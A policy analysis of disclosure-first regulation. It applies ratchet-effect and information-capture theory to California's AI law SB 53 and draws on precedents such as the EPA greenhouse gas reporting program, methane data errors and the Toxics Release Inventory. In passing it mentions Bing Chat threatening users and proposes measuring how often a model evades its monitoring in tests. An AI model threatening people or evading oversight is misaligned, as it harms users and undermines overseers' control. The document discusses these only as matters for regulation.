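Economists first studied this problem in planned economies. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) examines the practice of basing a factory's future targets partly on its current performance. A manager who does well this year earns a larger reward but faces a harder target next year. The resulting incentive to hold back is called the ratchet effect.

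Weitzman assumes that the planner sticks to a known procedure for revising targets. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) assumes that the planner cannot commit to one, which is closer to a legislature's position. Its main model has two periods and a firm that alone knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner sets terms, observes the firm's output, revises its estimate of the firm's productivity and sets new terms. A productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, because the planner then offers a more generous bonus. The firm may therefore produce less in the first period to hide its ability. The planner can make hiding less attractive by paying more per unit in the first period than would otherwise be sensible. Tirole and Laffont (1988) analyze a similar relationship, run entirely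 by short-term contracts, in which the principal observes the agent's cost or profit.

For an AI developer, safety work is the equivalent of output. A company that shows it can test every model thoroughly at modest cost makes it easier for a legislator to require the same tests of everyone. To avoid that, the company might describe less safety work than it does or, worse, do less. SB 53 adds a more immediate ratchet. A large developer that publishes an ambitious framework must then follow it or risk a penalty, so a careful lawyer might well advise the company to promise less than it intends to do.

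The effect may be weaker for AI companies than for Soviet factories. A new statute also binds a developer's rivals, so a developer with a strong safety program could gain from it. Competition might also weaken the effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a labor-market experiment in which workers could restrict their output to avoid higher requirements. Ratchet effects were substantial without competition and almost absent with it. AI developers compete for customers, some of whom presumably care about safety. But a developer subject to California law cannot choose a different legislature the way a worker can leave an employer who punishes good performance.

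These models point to rewarding candor as the remedy. A legislature that makes a useful practice mandatory could give companies that disclosed it early more time to comply. It could also set the requirement somewhat below the best practice any company has reported. Both would weaken the eventual rule a little in exchange for better information.

### Why companies stay silent, and why some speak up

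In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) treat disclosure as a game among the firms in an industry. Once one firm gives regulators information that supports a stricter rule, all the firms face the consequences. They illustrate this with two firms and the payoffs below, where Firm A's payoff comes first and higher is better.

| Outcome | Both firms lose from disclosure | Firm B can gain from disclosure |
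|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Only A reveals | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

If both firms lose from disclosure, each does best by staying silent as long as the other does too. In the last column, Firm B does better by disclosing whether or not Firm A does. Firm A expects this, so it discloses as well and gets 4 instead of 0. Firm A may disclose even if it only suspects that Firm B has these payoffs.

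This happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on the propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson Wax had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, and when it announced that it would stop using the harmful ones, it revealed that a ban was feasible. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might similarly reveal that a rule is feasible. Legislators should still ask who benefits, since a company may also volunteer information to bring about a rule that burdens its competitors.

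Firms that break with their industry to cooperate with regulators risk retaliation. A former vice president of a large retail company told researchers that trade association leaders and competitors had attacked the company for cooperating, and that competitors sometimes tried to delay its construction projects.

Regulators can change these payoffs. If companies believe that a rule is coming anyway, silence no longer protects them, and they have a reason to offer facts that might make the rule cheaper or less strict. A disclosure-first law can weaken this incentive if legislators promise to regulate only when the reports reveal a problem, because companies then gain more by staying silent. In the earlier example, a legislature that faced a 0.3 probability of high risk and a low capture rate was right to act when companies stayed silent. Announcing in advance that it would do so would also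 encourage companies to report.

In the game, a firm either tells the whole truth or says nothing. SB 53 rules out complete silence on the topics it covers, so partial answers are the more likely problem. Coglianese and colleagues see a clear advantage in mandatory reporting because lawmakers no longer hear only from firms with good news. But they add that companies seldom volunteer more than the law requires, so officials must already know what to ask. Officials also struggle to tell when an answer is incomplete. Under a five-year amnesty, companies gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 11,000 studies of toxic substances that they had failed to disclose, even though the law allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation.

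Penalties deter omissions only if they are large compared with what a company gains by hiding something. Suppose a developer thinks that an honest statement would raise the chance of a new rule by three percentage points, and that the rule would cost it $50 million. The expected cost of honesty is then $1.5 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if the attorney general were certain to discover a single false statement, the fine would not be enough to deter it, though damage to the company's reputation might be. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that penalties on individual decision makers also help, citing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives personally certify their companies' filings.

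Penalties cannot make firms disclose information that the law does not require. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. SB 53 would probably not have required one, because the threats injured nobody and posed no catastrophic risk. A standard format would help, because it could include the questions missing from SB 53's incident form and a question about which tests a model did badly on. Blank answers would then be easy to spot.

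Outside checks and employees can supply information that a company leaves out of its disclosures. When the US Food and Drug Administration was building a case for regulating tobacco in the 1990s, its laboratories spent weeks looking for signs of added nicotine and found nothing useful. Industry insiders were more helpful, and one informant confirmed that companies knew how to make nicotine-free tobacco. Such sources need protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, bars employers from punishing staff who report violations to it and from reaching settlements that stop staff from talking to it.

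Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators need some secrecy to get honest information. This is a good argument for exempting SB 53's reports from public records requests, though not for keeping them from legislators.

### Too much information

Companies can also influence a rule by supplying too much information, as Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. Wagner studies EPA rulemaking on pollution and toxic chemicals. The agency has to consider every comment it receives, and it knows that a court may later check whether it did. A well-funded company can send in more material at little cost. As the record grows longer and more technical, public interest groups run out of time and money to read it. The agency then hears mainly from industry and works on answering objections instead of designing a good rule. Wagner calls this information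 capture, and it can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and no company intends to overwhelm them.

Wagner's argument applies less well to California's Legislature than to the EPA. Legislators have no duty to answer every document, and courts do not strike down statutes because a committee overlooked a comment. SB 53 also covers only a handful of large developers. But a legislator may have one or two staff members who follow AI, and they can miss an important test result in a long technical report even if the developer did not mean to hide it. New York's office is closer to Wagner's setting because it can write regulations.

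Wagner's simplest remedy is a limit on length. One trade association's comments on an EPA proposal filled about a foot and a half of shelf space. When the dispute reached an appeals court, the association had to fit its case into 100 pages, and its representative later admitted that some of the original complaints had been "just whining". She would also make companies verify their data, and would have a small team of officials draft a first proposal before any interest group could contact them. In product licensing, she would pit rival companies against each other, so that each had a reason to expose weak points in the other's evidence.

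Wagner wants agencies to log their contacts with companies and make detailed records available, while Coglianese and colleagues value confidential conversations. An agency could partly satisfy both by disclosing that a meeting took place and keeping sensitive details confidential. For AI reports, a short standard summary with the full evidence attached would probably be better than a strict page limit, since an auditor may need details that a legislator can skip.

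### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy multiplied in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. The publication Transformer wrote at the time that these calls implied SB 1047 was not based on evidence, and that many of the people making them doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers set out the academic version of the position in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted more transparency from developers and better tools for monitoring harms after release, but they also held that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

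Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that demanding more evidence can make evidence harder to get if it delays the laws that would produce it. They considered the statement's milestones too vague to tell when policymakers had reached them. For instance, the statement called for a taxonomy of AI risks, although a large database already reviewed and classified them. They also argued that existing evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and that companies facing regulation fund or employ many of the researchers who produce it.

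Two of Casper and colleagues' arguments are weaker than they look. They set a 2024 letter against SB 1047 beside similar statements from 1965 about tobacco and from 1990 about climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but opponents of a rule will use much the same words whether the evidence is thin or, as with smoking in 1965, strong and ignored. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the letter's seventeen signatories had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. Readers should have been told, but the affiliations do not make the signatories' reasoning wrong.

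In July 2025, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. They saw expert disagreement about a risk as a reason for policymakers to look for ways to get evidence faster. Eight of the twenty authors, including all three leaders of California's working group, had also worked on the California report that shaped SB 53.

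Both sides want reporting duties now and accept that limited evidence can count against a substantive rule, although Casper and colleagues add that it need not be decisive. Casper and colleagues also list fifteen kinds of law that would produce evidence. SB 53 includes some of these, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but it does not require developers to register their models, disclose how much computing power they use, or give the authorities unredacted versions of their published documents.

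People still disagree about how much evidence a substantive rule should require. In the earlier example, a rule is worth passing once the probability of high risk exceeds 0.2. A legislature that required a probability of at least 0.5 would reject the rule at 0.3 and do worse by 10 on average than if it had passed it. One that passed the rule at 0.05 would do worse by 15 than if it had rejected it. A standard of proof that is too high or too low can therefore lead to large losses, and the right standard depends on the rule's cost and what it prevents.

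A legislature that does not pass a rule is still making a choice, and that choice is sensible only if the risk is low enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* Casper and colleagues quote, would object that the probability of catastrophe from future AI cannot be meaningfully estimated without past data to calibrate it. They are right that an exact figure would be falsely precise, but company reports could at least narrow the range of plausible estimates by showing how often safeguards fail, even if they cannot give the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

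### Substitute or first step

A disclosure law could make stronger rules less likely, because legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can answer every new bill by asking the state to wait for the reports. It could also make stronger rules easier to pass. Later bills can use its tested definitions and rely on an agency with some experience, and the reports may contain facts that persuade people.

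California's history fits neither prediction neatly. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law, so disclosure is unlikely to have displaced a stronger statute. Substitution is easier to see within the bill, where legislators kept the reporting duties but dropped the audits. The Illinois audit requirement and Newsom's recent proposal for third-party oversight show that a disclosure law does not end demand for stronger rules. But both came before California's first statutory reports, so those reports cannot have contributed to either.

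*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use. It finds that a weak safety requirement can lead to a less safe product than no requirement. This does not directly support the pessimists, because the result concerns minimum safety levels and SB 53's reporting duties do not set one.

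The claim that disclosure replaces regulation is also hard to reconcile with the ratchet effect. If companies hold information back to avoid new rules, they must believe that disclosure can lead to them. They might also fear lawsuits or bad publicity, but those fears would remain even if they were sure that no rule would follow. Companies are therefore most likely to file guarded reports under the laws that are most likely to lead to regulation.

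A legislature could ease this problem by passing a substantive rule that takes effect in, say, three years unless the evidence shows by then that the rule is unnecessary. Because the rule would take effect if the legislature learned nothing, companies would gain nothing by keeping quiet, and opponents could not use the wait for reports as a reason to do nothing. Companies would, however, have a strong incentive to submit large amounts of reassuring material, so the law would need standard formats and independent checks from the start.

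## The EPA greenhouse gas reporting program as a precedent

The United States has already required reports from large companies before deciding how to regulate them. Since 2010, the EPA has collected yearly greenhouse gas figures from thousands of power plants, factories, gas fields and fuel suppliers through its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Officials later used the figures in several binding policies, but rarely to decide how strict a rule should be.

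### From a budget clause to a national rule

The program began with the appropriations act for fiscal year 2008, dated December 26, 2007, which set aside at least $3.5 million for the EPA to write a rule requiring large emitters in every sector of the economy to report their greenhouse gases. The act gave the agency nine months to produce a draft and eighteen to finish. The EPA published the final rule on October 30, 2009, about four months late. *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (Jenks and Dewey, 2025), a commentary from Harvard Law School, says that Congress considered reporting a first step toward more comprehensive regulation. Supporters of California's SB 53 describe that law in much the same way.

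Congress told the EPA to use its existing authority under the Clean Air Act. Section 114 of the act lets the agency require companies to monitor their emissions, keep records and report, once or continuously, to carry out any provision of the act. The agency interpreted this broadly. Its *Information Collection Request for the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2023), a filing for the White House budget office, justified the reports as relevant to "future policy decisions". The agency did not have to name the later rule that would use the data.

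The EPA, which received the reports, could also limit emissions through a later rule without a new statute, because the Supreme Court had held in April 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act.

### Who reports, and how

A facility must report if it emits at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Carbon dioxide equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as the gases emitted. In 2009 the EPA compared thresholds of 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 tons, weighing the share of emissions each would cover against the number of companies that would have to report.

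A lower threshold was unattractive because each facility it added would emit less than 25,000 tons a year. The country emits a little over 6 billion tons a year, so capturing another 1%, about 60 million tons, would take at least 2,400 more reporters. Raising the threshold to 100,000 tons would reduce paperwork but lose more data per facility than lowering it would gain. Each 1,000 facilities excused would remove between 25 million and 100 million tons, or roughly 0.4% to 1.6% of the national total.

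Jenks and Dewey cite an EPA estimate that about 8,000 facilities and suppliers reported for 2023 and accounted for 85% to 90% of US emissions. That share depends heavily on the suppliers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump EPA to Stop Tracking Emissions From Biggest Polluters* (2025), polluters reported about 2.6 billion tons for 2023, less than half of the national total. Fuel suppliers separately report the carbon dioxide their products will release when burned, so the EPA can count car exhaust without collecting reports from drivers.

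The EPA could make this comparison because it could estimate a plant's emissions from its fuel use before the plant reported anything. California had no similar way to estimate how much risk a given compute threshold would cover.

The rule also prescribes how to calculate emissions. Every company in an industry follows the same methods, so an official can compare one refinery with another. Companies enter their figures in an online system. Software and EPA staff then check them for errors, and a facility with a suspicious figure must correct it or explain why it is right. To help companies report, the agency had run more than 140 training webinars and answered about 40,000 questions by 2023.

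Once the system existed, the EPA could add questions with little extra work for its staff. When it proposed new reporting requirements for oil and gas in 2023, it expected the extra checking to take its staff 2,080 hours a year, about one full-time job, but it estimated the extra cost to companies at $92 million a year.

Anyone can look up a facility's emissions on a public website and sort the results by place, industry or gas. To publish this data, the EPA had to decide what companies could keep secret. It normally decides confidentiality claims one at a time, but in 2010 it realized that this would take too long for thousands of reports. Instead, it decided in advance which items on the forms would be confidential for every company. Companies could object before the decisions became final, but they could not claim secrecy for emissions data. Under SB 53, by contrast, each developer chooses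 its own redactions and justifies them afterward.

### What later policies took from the data

The EPA filing and Jenks and Dewey's commentary describe many uses of the reports. The table lists those most directly relevant to binding policy.

| Later policy | What the reported data did | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Methane standards for oil and gas | Updated the equipment counts and leak rates behind the EPA's estimates | Helped to estimate what requirements would achieve |
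| Standards for power plants and landfills | Described current emissions across each industry | Helped the EPA judge what was achievable |
| Phasedown of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases | Supplied the baseline for the cuts | Helped fix the permitted quantities |
| Methane charge of 2022 | Supplied the emissions on which companies would pay | Determined the size of each bill |
| Tax credit for storing carbon dioxide | Recorded how much a company had stored | Supported each company's claim |
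| Hawaii's emissions reduction plan | Gave each facility a baseline | Let the state check whether facilities met their targets |

The data had the clearest effect where the EPA needed figures to carry out a law. In 2020, Congress ordered a phasedown of hydrofluorocarbons and wrote the cuts into the statute as percentages of a baseline. Suppliers' reports helped the EPA convert those percentages into tons and divide the allowances among companies. The reports did not persuade Congress to pass the law, nor did they show how deep the cuts should be.

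The effect on the oil and gas standards is harder to judge. Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA bases standards on the best system of reducing emissions that companies have adequately demonstrated, taking cost into account. Its 2016 methane standards relied largely on equipment requirements and regular leak inspections. Officials cannot determine from a facility's reported tonnage how often to inspect it, but the tonnage can change their estimate of an inspection's value. Suppose an inspection costs $1,000 and prevents one ton of methane emissions. If better data show that such sites leak half as much as the agency thought, the cost doubles to $2,000 a ton, and the agency may decide that less frequent inspections are enough.

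Better data can make a rule more accurate without making it stricter, and this may have happened with the EPA's reporting program. The EPA says in its filing that reports from oil and gas companies informed "targeted improvements" to the 2016 standards and updated the estimates behind them. It cites an October 2018 notice in which the first Trump administration proposed to loosen parts of those standards, including the inspection schedule. The reporting program therefore informed both the Obama administration's standards and the proposal to weaken them.

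This is still weak evidence that the reports changed a decision. In the filing, the EPA does not name a requirement that would have been different without them. The agency was also asking for permission to collect more data, so it had a reason to list every use it could find. It had the opposite incentive in 2025, when it proposed ending most reporting. It argued then that it had other sources and could send companies targeted questions whenever it planned a rule. That is probably true of some rules, but a one-time survey cannot show a trend, and companies answering it would know which rule their answers might affect.

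Jenks and Dewey make a stronger case for the data's general value, arguing that officials who can see emissions across a whole industry can tell why some companies emit more than others, and so what reductions the higher emitters could reasonably achieve. According to the EPA's 2023 filing, the agency's staff learned how many facilities an industry had, how much each could produce, and which controls they already used. Officials need such facts to estimate how many companies a rule would affect and how much those companies would have to change.

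A substantive rule can also improve the reports it draws on. In November 2016 the EPA added new monitoring methods to the reporting rule to match its oil and gas standards. A company that inspected for leaks to comply with the standards could then use the results in its report.

Reporting does not lead to regulation if officials do not want to regulate. The National Security Archive (2026), a research institute at George Washington University that obtains government records, quotes an environmental data specialist who points out that federal figures show Texas emitting more greenhouse gases than any other state. Yet Texas does not even have its own reporting requirement.

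### The methane charge

The reports had their most direct role in policy under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which imposed a charge on methane from large oil and gas facilities based on the emissions they reported to the EPA. Each facility had an allowance, which for most producers depended on how much gas they sold. Companies would pay $900 for each ton above the allowance in 2024, $1,200 in 2025 and $1,500 from 2026.

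Congress could hardly have designed the methane charge this way without the reporting program, which had already defined the facilities, the methods and the yearly deadline. This may be the best example of a disclosure law making a stronger law easier to pass, though the reports themselves may not have convinced any legislator that a methane charge was needed.

The charge also made errors in the reports expensive. Suppose a company with an allowance of 2,000 tons reports 3,000. For 2024 it would owe 1,000 × $900 = $900,000. If it emitted 9,000 tons, it should have owed 7,000 × $900 = $6.3 million. The company would have reported a third of its emissions but paid a seventh of what it owed, because the allowance covered most of the tons it reported.

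Congress therefore also told the EPA to revise its methods for oil and gas. In its filing, the EPA said the revision was meant to make reports reflect total methane emissions and rest on empirical data, and to let companies submit their own measurements to show how much they owed.

### The missing methane

The old methods relied heavily on emission factors. An emission factor is the average release from one kind of equipment, which a company multiplies by the number of pieces it has. If the factor for a valve is one ton a year, a company with 1,000 of those valves reports 1,000 tons. But if one valve jams open and releases 2,000 tons, the company can follow the rules and still report 1,000 tons, about a third of what it actually released.

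This kind of error matters for methane because a small number of very large leaks account for much of the total. In 2018, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues combined measurements at individual sites, checked them against aircraft surveys, and estimated that the US oil and gas supply chain released about 60% more methane than the EPA reported in its national figures. A 2024 study led by Stanford researchers used nearly a million aerial measurements of sites in six producing regions and found emissions averaging three times the EPA's estimate, according to the National Security Archive.

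Both studies used the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Inventory for comparison, so neither directly tests what companies reported. The inventory estimates emissions for the whole country, including facilities too small to report, while the reporting program covers larger facilities individually. The EPA uses company reports to improve the inventory's estimates, so a poor emission factor can affect both the reports and the inventory. But the Stanford study does not show that the average company reported a third of its methane.

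Some of the missing methane probably came from sites that did not have to report. The National Security Archive cites research finding that low-producing wells account for around 6% of US oil and gas output but emit roughly half of the methane. Many belong to small operators below the reporting threshold. A threshold that covers most greenhouse gas emissions can therefore cover a much smaller share of the particular gas that a rule is meant to reduce.

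The EPA finished revising its oil and gas methods in May 2024. According to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, most of the changes first applied to emissions in 2025. Companies would have to count sources that the program had missed, such as wastewater tanks, engine vents and very large individual leaks. Around the same time, the agency created a program that certified outside groups to find such leaks, using satellites and other tools, and report them to the agency. These groups could then catch leaks that a company had overlooked or avoided looking for.

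Industry expected the new figures to look bad. In 2023 an energy analyst told a private trade group meeting that the revision would be a "major PR headache", because companies would have to report releases that had "potentially" gone unreported. In 2025 a consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise four to ten times. In spring 2026 another put the increase at about 16%. The gas producer EQT has since named the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. These forecasts may describe different groups of companies, and outsiders cannot tell which was more accurate until the EPA publishes the 2025 reports.

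The EPA made these changes fourteen years after its methane reporting rule began in 2010. By then it had issued its first methane standards using the older data. Those standards were still useful despite the errors, since a rule requiring companies to find and repair leaks can work even if nobody knows the total amount leaked. But if leaks were larger than the estimates, inspections were more cost-effective than the EPA believed, and it may have required too few of them.

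### The attempt to end the reports

Congress turned against the methane charge before any company had to pay it. In November 2024, the EPA issued a rule on how companies should calculate and file what they owed. On March 14, 2025, a joint resolution of Congress disapproved the rule, so the first filings, due that September, never became mandatory. The charge remained in the statute, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act later delayed it to 2034.

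In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 of the program's 47 categories of facilities and suppliers. It had to treat oil and gas separately, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, because the Inflation Reduction Act still required it to collect that data. The agency proposed suspending reports for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034, when the methane charge is due to return. It estimated that companies would save at least $303 million a year. That is roughly $38,000 for each of the 8,000 reporting facilities and suppliers.

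The EPA argued that it did not need the data because it had not developed emissions standards for most of the industries that reported. The program was meant to inform later rules, so the absence of those rules became an argument for ending it. The same reasoning applies to any program that requires disclosure before rules are written. It has some merit, since a government should not demand reports forever on the chance that someone may one day use them. But without the reports, a later administration that wants such rules would have less evidence to base them on.

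The EPA now interprets section 114 of the Clean Air Act as requiring a closer connection between continuous reporting and a specific purpose in the Act. If the courts agree that this is the best reading of the law, no later administration could restore a similar program without new legislation. The EPA also argued more narrowly that section 114 allows it to collect the data but does not require it to. Jenks and Dewey note that if the EPA wins on this ground, a future administration could bring the program back, though only after a new rulemaking and a gap in the data.

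They also object that the EPA dismissed the needs of everyone else who uses the reports. The tax authorities rely on them to check claims for storing carbon dioxide, and several states use them for their own inventories. The EPA replied that others could collect what they needed themselves, but companies might then have to answer several sets of questions instead of one. In its proposal, the EPA suggested voluntary reporting as a replacement but admitted that this could produce "incomplete or piecemeal reports".

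Much of the oil and gas industry asked the EPA to keep the program. The American Petroleum Institute, ExxonMobil, Shell and the US Chamber of Commerce all filed comments supporting it. Gas companies use the figures to show investors and foreign buyers that they have reduced their methane emissions, so they benefit from having official figures, especially low ones. Some of the same groups were also privately pressing for easier methods for reporting methane, and the Petroleum Institute met EPA staff at least four times about them in 2025.

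Support for repeal was narrower. The oil company Continental Resources wanted the program eliminated, and the Ohio Oil and Gas Association suggested making it voluntary. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked for more time to report, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*.

The EPA has not yet carried out the repeal, but it has twice postponed the reports for 2025. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved the deadline from March 31 to October 30, 2026. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, reported that the agency expected to finish the repeal by then. In October, EPA (2026) extended the deadline again, to March 10, 2027, and said it was still considering comments on the proposal. The duty to report remains for now, but the public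 is still waiting for the first full year of data from the revised methane methods.

Other official data have also stopped. The EPA failed to release its national inventory two years in a row, and University of Maryland researchers produced their own report, according to *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026). *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, an alert from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes how some states have expanded their reporting programs. A center at the University of Texas is designing a voluntary substitute.

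Since a change of government, the EPA has been removing the rules that the reports were supposed to inform, despite having years of detailed reports. In February, it rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles (EPA, 2026). In September, it repealed most of its greenhouse gas requirements for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026). It is also reconsidering its climate standards for oil and gas, with comments due on December 18, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

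### How far the comparison with AI goes

Lawmakers created both the climate program and SB 53 when they were not ready to set limits. Companies also seem to respond much as ratchet effect theory predicts. In 2017 a BP executive described an industry program of voluntary methane cuts as a way to "stave off future regulation", according to an email that congressional investigators later found. The executive expected that what companies did voluntarily, "and not much more", would become the regulation. An AI developer deciding what to put in its published framework could reason the same way.

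A ton of carbon dioxide is the same wherever a company emits it, so officials can add tons together, compare facilities and track them over time. AI developers have no agreed unit for catastrophic risk, and SB 53 lets each one describe its own thresholds and assessments. California could ask for narrower, more comparable figures, such as how often a model evaded its monitoring in a standard test. These figures would be a weaker guide to overall danger than tons are to warming, but they would be more useful to a legislator than assurances that each developer words differently.

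The EPA's data had large errors even though the program used a good unit of measurement. Outsiders found the errors because they could fly over a gas field and measure the methane without the company's help. Nobody can do the equivalent for an AI model that a developer uses only internally. The methane case is therefore a good reason to give independent evaluators access to models, and to start audits, which California dropped, sooner than a legislature might think necessary.

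The EPA receives reports from 8,000 facilities, so it can spot an unusual figure by comparing it with hundreds of others, and it can calculate meaningful averages. California will receive reports from only a handful of AI developers, but its staff could read every report closely and call the company with questions, which the EPA could never do for each facility.

The EPA could use its findings to set standards under the Clean Air Act, while California's agencies would need new legislation to do the same with SB 53 reports. But SB 53's reporting duties are harder for the executive branch to undo. They are in the statute itself, so a governor could not end them through rulemaking, whereas the EPA's reporting requirement rests mostly on a regulation that the agency can try to repeal.

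Companies that reported to the EPA had reasons to defend the program, because investors, gas buyers, states and tax officials all used the published figures. The frameworks published under California's SB 53 might attract similar users, such as insurers or large customers. The law's confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries probably will not, because almost nobody outside the state government will see them.

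A delay as long as the climate program's would be a bigger problem for AI regulation. The EPA issued its first methane standards six years after its methane reporting rule, and took another eight years to revise the reporting methods. The same six-year lag after SB 53's first annual reports in 2027 would put a substantive rule in 2033. Gas wells and valves change little in six years, so old data about them can still support a new rule, but AI developers would probably have replaced the models described in their 2027 reports long before 2033.

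## Other reporting programs and the rules that followed or did not

The EPA's greenhouse gas reports informed many policies but did not clearly determine any of them. Other reporting programs were each more closely linked to one later decision, which makes it easier to check whether the reports affected it.

| Program | What companies reported | Decision the reports were meant to inform | What happened |
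|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory, from 1988 | Pounds of each listed chemical released | None in particular; the main aim was to inform communities | Congress passed strict air toxics provisions in 1990 |
| US swap data, from 2012 | Details of each trade | How much business makes a firm a regulated dealer | Regulators kept a temporary threshold in 2018 |
| EU emissions trading, from 2005 | Verified carbon dioxide emissions | How many emission allowances to issue | Prices crashed in 2006, and limits tightened from 2008 |
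| California emissions reports, from 2009 | Verified greenhouse gas emissions | The size of the state's emissions cap | The cap began in 2013 with no price crash |
| EPA request to oil and gas companies, 2016 | Equipment, emissions and controls | Methane limits for existing sites | The EPA withdrew it within four months |
| US federal AI reports, from 2024 | Training plans, security and test results | Defense policy on AI | The president revoked the underlying order in January 2025 |

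### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which President Reagan signed in October 1986. One section required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. According to James Hamilton's history of the program, *Regulation through Revelation* (2005), the EPA had until June 1987 to issue a reporting form, and companies had until July 1, 1988, to submit their figures for 1987.

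The law covered manufacturers with at least ten employees that made or used any of over 300 chemicals above certain amounts. Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In April 1989, EPA (1989) announced the first results, from 17,500 facilities. The figures add up to 22.5 billion pounds, of which 2.7 billion went into the air.

The EPA's administrator, William Reilly, immediately said, "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act." Nineteen months later, President George H. W. Bush signed one. Its air toxics provisions listed 189 pollutants and required the EPA to set standards for the industries that emitted them. The inventory is therefore a popular example of disclosure leading to regulation.

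Officials used the figures to argue for the bill. When the second year's data came out, Reilly again urged Congress to pass it, according to EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available*. After the bill became law, the agency's overview of the air toxics provisions cited the 2.7 billion pounds to explain why the country needed them.

But the push for a new law predated the data. In 1987, before any company had filed a report, a Senate committee approved a clean air bill with air toxics controls. Bush promised stronger clean air laws in his 1988 campaign, and when Reilly announced the first totals, he also said that the administration would introduce a bill. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, had kept acid rain legislation off the Senate floor as majority leader, but George Mitchell, who had been writing clean air bills for years, replaced him in January 1989.

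Congress also had ample evidence that the existing air toxics provision did not work. The provision required the EPA to judge each pollutant's danger to health before setting a limit, and in nearly twenty years the agency had regulated only seven pollutants. The 1990 law instead told the EPA to base its first standards on what the cleanest plants in an industry already achieved. Congress could not have gotten that approach from the inventory, which showed how much companies released but not which controls the cleanest plants used.

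The totals were a poor guide to danger as well. Reilly acknowledged that they did not show how fast a plant released a chemical, how concentrated it was or how many people breathed it in. Sodium sulfate alone made up 95% of the releases into water, or about 9.2 billion pounds, and roughly 41% of the national total. The EPA had already proposed to take it off the list because it was not expected to harm people or the environment. The total fell to 6.2 billion pounds in the second year, but much of the drop came from removing sodium sulfate from the count.

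The inventory therefore probably made it somewhat easier to pass a law that was already likely to pass. A large, simple number helps a politician explain a problem on television, and an industry can't easily dispute figures that its own members filed. But there is no good evidence that the reports changed what the air toxics provisions required, and Congress might well have passed much the same provisions without the reports.

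The reports had a clearer effect on smaller decisions. The EPA used them to negotiate 80% cuts in toxic air emissions from the country's 40 worst plants. Grayson (1992), in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*, describes a voluntary program that used the inventory to set targets for cutting 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Congress also expanded the reporting through a law of November 1990 that required companies to add information on how they recycled and treated toxic chemicals (EPA, 2015).

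Ordinary regulation may deserve some of the credit for falling emissions. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, the economist Linda Bui concludes that people have overstated what the inventory achieved and underestimated the benefits of existing limits on non-toxic pollutants. She thinks the inventory most likely worked through state and local governments, which used the disclosures. If so, California's published frameworks might have more influence on another state's legislature or a city's purchasing rules than on California's own statutes.

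### The swap dealer threshold

California's Department of Technology must advise each year on which AI developers SB 53 should cover. US financial regulators faced a very similar question about swap dealers and had far more data to answer it.

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a variable one. The notional amount is the sum on which they calculate the payments. The parties exchange only the interest, so a swap with a notional amount of $10 million does not put $10 million at risk.

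After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required firms that deal in swaps to register and follow rules on risk management, collateral and record-keeping. Congress exempted firms that did only a little dealing and left regulators to set the limit. In 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set it at $3 billion of notional amount over twelve months for most swaps.

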